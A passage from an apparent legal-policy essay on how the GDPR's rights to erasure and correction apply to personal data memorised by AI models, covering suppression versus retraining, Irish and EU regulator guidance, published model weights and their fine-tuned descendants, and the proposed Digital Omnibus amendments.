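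The remedies rank differently when the model has invented the facts. No document in the corpus reports the murders, so there is nothing to delete, and a model retrained on the same corpus might invent the same crime or a different one. Suppression, the weakest remedy for Kovel, may be the most useful one here. But the true details in the answer may well come from the weights, and for those the remedies rank as they do for Kovel.

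Web search can also help. noyb observed that ChatGPT had stopped calling the man a murderer once it began looking people up online, though the false information might remain in the model. Search hurts Kovel because it finds a true report, but it can protect someone about whom there is nothing to find. That protection is lost when someone runs the same model without search.

Balancing is simple in his case. In a 2022 delisting judgment, *TU and RE v Google*, the Court of Justice held that the right to information carries no weight when more than a minor part of the content is inaccurate. The person must supply evidence of the inaccuracy but does not need a court ruling first. Placing that burden on the person makes sense when the company runs a search engine, which did not write the page. It is harder to justify for a chatbot company, because its own system generated the accusation.

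### Keeping data out in the first place

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC is their lead authority under the GDPR. If the chatbot company is based there, Kovel's complaint will probably go to the DPC too.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its work before a product launches. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes five years of voluntary talks in which companies present their plans and the regulator suggests changes. It reports a significant increase in talks about AI. The chapter on data protection has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for erasure.

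The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) has the same emphasis. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read once a user connected an email or messaging account. The DPC told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The DPC also obtained commitments from several companies on special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health data, and reminded people that they can opt out of training.

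This could matter to Kovel because a client who connects an agent to an email account exposes every message in which Kovel or anyone else discussed the hearing, and she would never know. She can't opt out of something she doesn't know about, so a general ban on training with private messages protects her better than an opt-out. But the statement does not cover data that a model has already learned.

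The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) set out what a company should do before and after it collects text from public web pages. The company should define what it needs, skip sites that structurally contain certain kinds of data or clearly oppose scraping, and delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible. It can also limit memorisation during training. The EDPB recommends using reliable sources and timestamping each item, which might help a model learn that Kovel's reinstatement came after her hearing.

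These measures also affect whether the company was allowed to scrape the text. A company that relies on its legitimate interest must show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB counts safeguards in the company's favour, including measures that help people exercise their rights. A developer that cannot act on erasure requests, even because of cost, therefore has a weaker case for having collected the data.

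For sensitive data, the EDPB draws on delisting law. In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine cannot check every page in advance for sensitive data and has obligations only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, if the company takes measures against collecting and spreading such data. It wants companies to check case by case whether the analogy holds. The analogy is limited because a search engine has to cover the whole web to be useful, whereas a developer can leave out a patients' forum and still have a good chatbot.

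### Copies and fine-tuned descendants

An order against one company reaches only what that company controls. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **The company runs the model itself** and sells access to it. It has to update one model.
- **It has given the model to known recipients.** On the CNIL's view, telling them about the erasure is not enough. The company must also send them an updated version and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use only that one.
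- **It has published the weights.** It can hardly reach everyone who has a copy. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

Grasshoff and colleagues worry about the network traffic that updates would cause, since models run to many gigabytes. That seems a minor obstacle for known recipients, who have already downloaded the model once. It is harder to correct the versions they have modified since. A business that fine-tuned the old model on its own data would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected one, or try to remove Kovel from its own version. If a model was built from several others, it may not be clear which correction it needs. A company whose model learns continually faces a similar problem with its own versions, because each one builds on those before it.

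Published models could come with an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software, as Grasshoff and colleagues suggest, though nobody could force users to keep it switched on. A public notice asking everyone to remove Ana Kovel from their copies would reveal that the model contains information about her. The company could avoid this by releasing periodic updates that cover thousands of unnamed people, but anyone who kept the old version could still compare it with the new one to look for what was removed.

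Kovel can also complain to a business if she knows it runs a descendant of the model, because the business is a controller in its own right for what it does with that descendant. But a complaint to one company, whether the original developer or a business far down the chain, leaves her story in the other companies' models. The man in the Norwegian case has even less help, because a company that has published inaccurate data has no duty comparable to the one in Article 17(2) when someone asks only for a correction.

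The developer of a model that runs only on its own servers can repair a mistake later, so suppression followed by removal in the next version may be a reasonable plan for Kovel. Once a model's weights are public, no later order can fully undo the release. It would therefore be proportionate for an authority to demand more thorough removal and testing before the weights are published than it would for a hosted chatbot.

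### The Digital Omnibus

Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* summarises the revisions to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A new Article 88c would recognise the development and operation of AI, including training, as a possible legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people would get an unconditional right to object.

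Member states opposed this article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But a compromise of 3 September brought it back, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. It is now Article 88bis in the position the Council adopted on 21 October.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the adopted text lets companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The text keeps the balancing test and the right to object under Article 21, which is weaker than the unconditional right to object that the Commission proposed. Kovel's objection would have been enough under that proposal, but under Article 21 the company may still argue that it has compelling grounds to continue.

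The Council did not change the definition of personal data but added an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names. Much as in *EDPS v SRB*, such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them. The GDPR would apply again if that recipient passed the data to someone who can.

noyb called the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that processing in the context of AI would become lawful automatically, even for people who were never customers and for posts that are decades old. The added references to the right to object and to technical safeguards change nothing, in its view, because those rules apply anyway. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a more cautious version of the argument in March about the Commission's text, warning that it could be read as a presumption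 that large-scale reuse is legal and could make the right to object ineffective.

Supporters deny that the Commission's proposal makes an exception for AI. EAIF (2026), an industry group, pointed out that the balancing test remains mandatory under the proposal and said that the article gives legal certainty to established practice. White reports that Ireland's government, which chaired the Council's negotiations, defends the whole package as a way to cut compliance costs while "maintaining established policy goals".

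noyb is right that the references to existing rights add little, but "automatically" goes too far if companies still have to pass the balancing test. EDRi's worry is more realistic. A regulator who reads in the GDPR itself that AI training can be a legitimate interest may not examine the balance very hard. For Kovel, the article would weaken the claim that the company scraped her story unlawfully and leave her to rely on her objection. It would affect whether the company owes her erasure more than what erasure consists of.

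Another part of the package does deal with data inside models. It concerns only special category data, which developers would be allowed to process if they picked them up incidentally and tried to avoid doing so. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, calls the logic "avoid–remove–protect". The wording has changed as the text moved through the institutions:

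| Version | When sensitive data may stay in the model | What the company must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort, notably re-engineering the model | The same, and prevent other further use, document the assessment and monitor the measures |
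| Council position, October 2026 | Erasure is technically impossible | Keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |

The Commission's wording comes from a document by the European dentists' association (CED, 2026), and the last row follows Cornelißen's summary. If that summary matches the final text exactly, cost alone would no longer be an excuse.

The recitals in the May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) accepted that a model may retain personal data and referred to sensitive data "memorised" in it. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's original view that a model stores no personal data. The draft's new permission did not cover data that users type into prompts, a limit that Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported, so a company could not use it to keep what a client typed about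 Kovel's health.

Some people who otherwise support the package criticize this mechanism. EAIF objects that a company has to process sensitive data to detect them, which it calls a structural paradox. An auditor who needs a list of Kovel's secrets to test whether they are gone faces the same difficulty. This is a reason to protect the search and keep it short, but not to skip it, since a company has to find the data before it can remove them. CERRE wants the duty to apply throughout a model's life, and the May draft already moved in that direction.

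The rule would cover Kovel's hereditary condition but not her disciplinary hearing, which is not special category data. Oddly, the law would then expressly let a company fall back on suppression for the condition, while Article 17 would still require erasure of the hearing data and mention no fallback. The company would surely argue that if suppression is good enough for a diagnosis, it is good enough for a hearing. Kovel could reply that the fallback is a condition for handling sensitive data and does not limit what the company owes to someone who asks for erasure. Her reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, but legislators could prevent the dispute with one clarifying sentence.

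They still have time to add it. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb had counted Germany among its supporters. Germany's objections included the missing impact assessment and, according to Cornelißen, weak protection for trade secrets. Until the institutions agree, an authority has to judge Kovel's complaint under the present GDPR, which has no special rule for personal data in a model.
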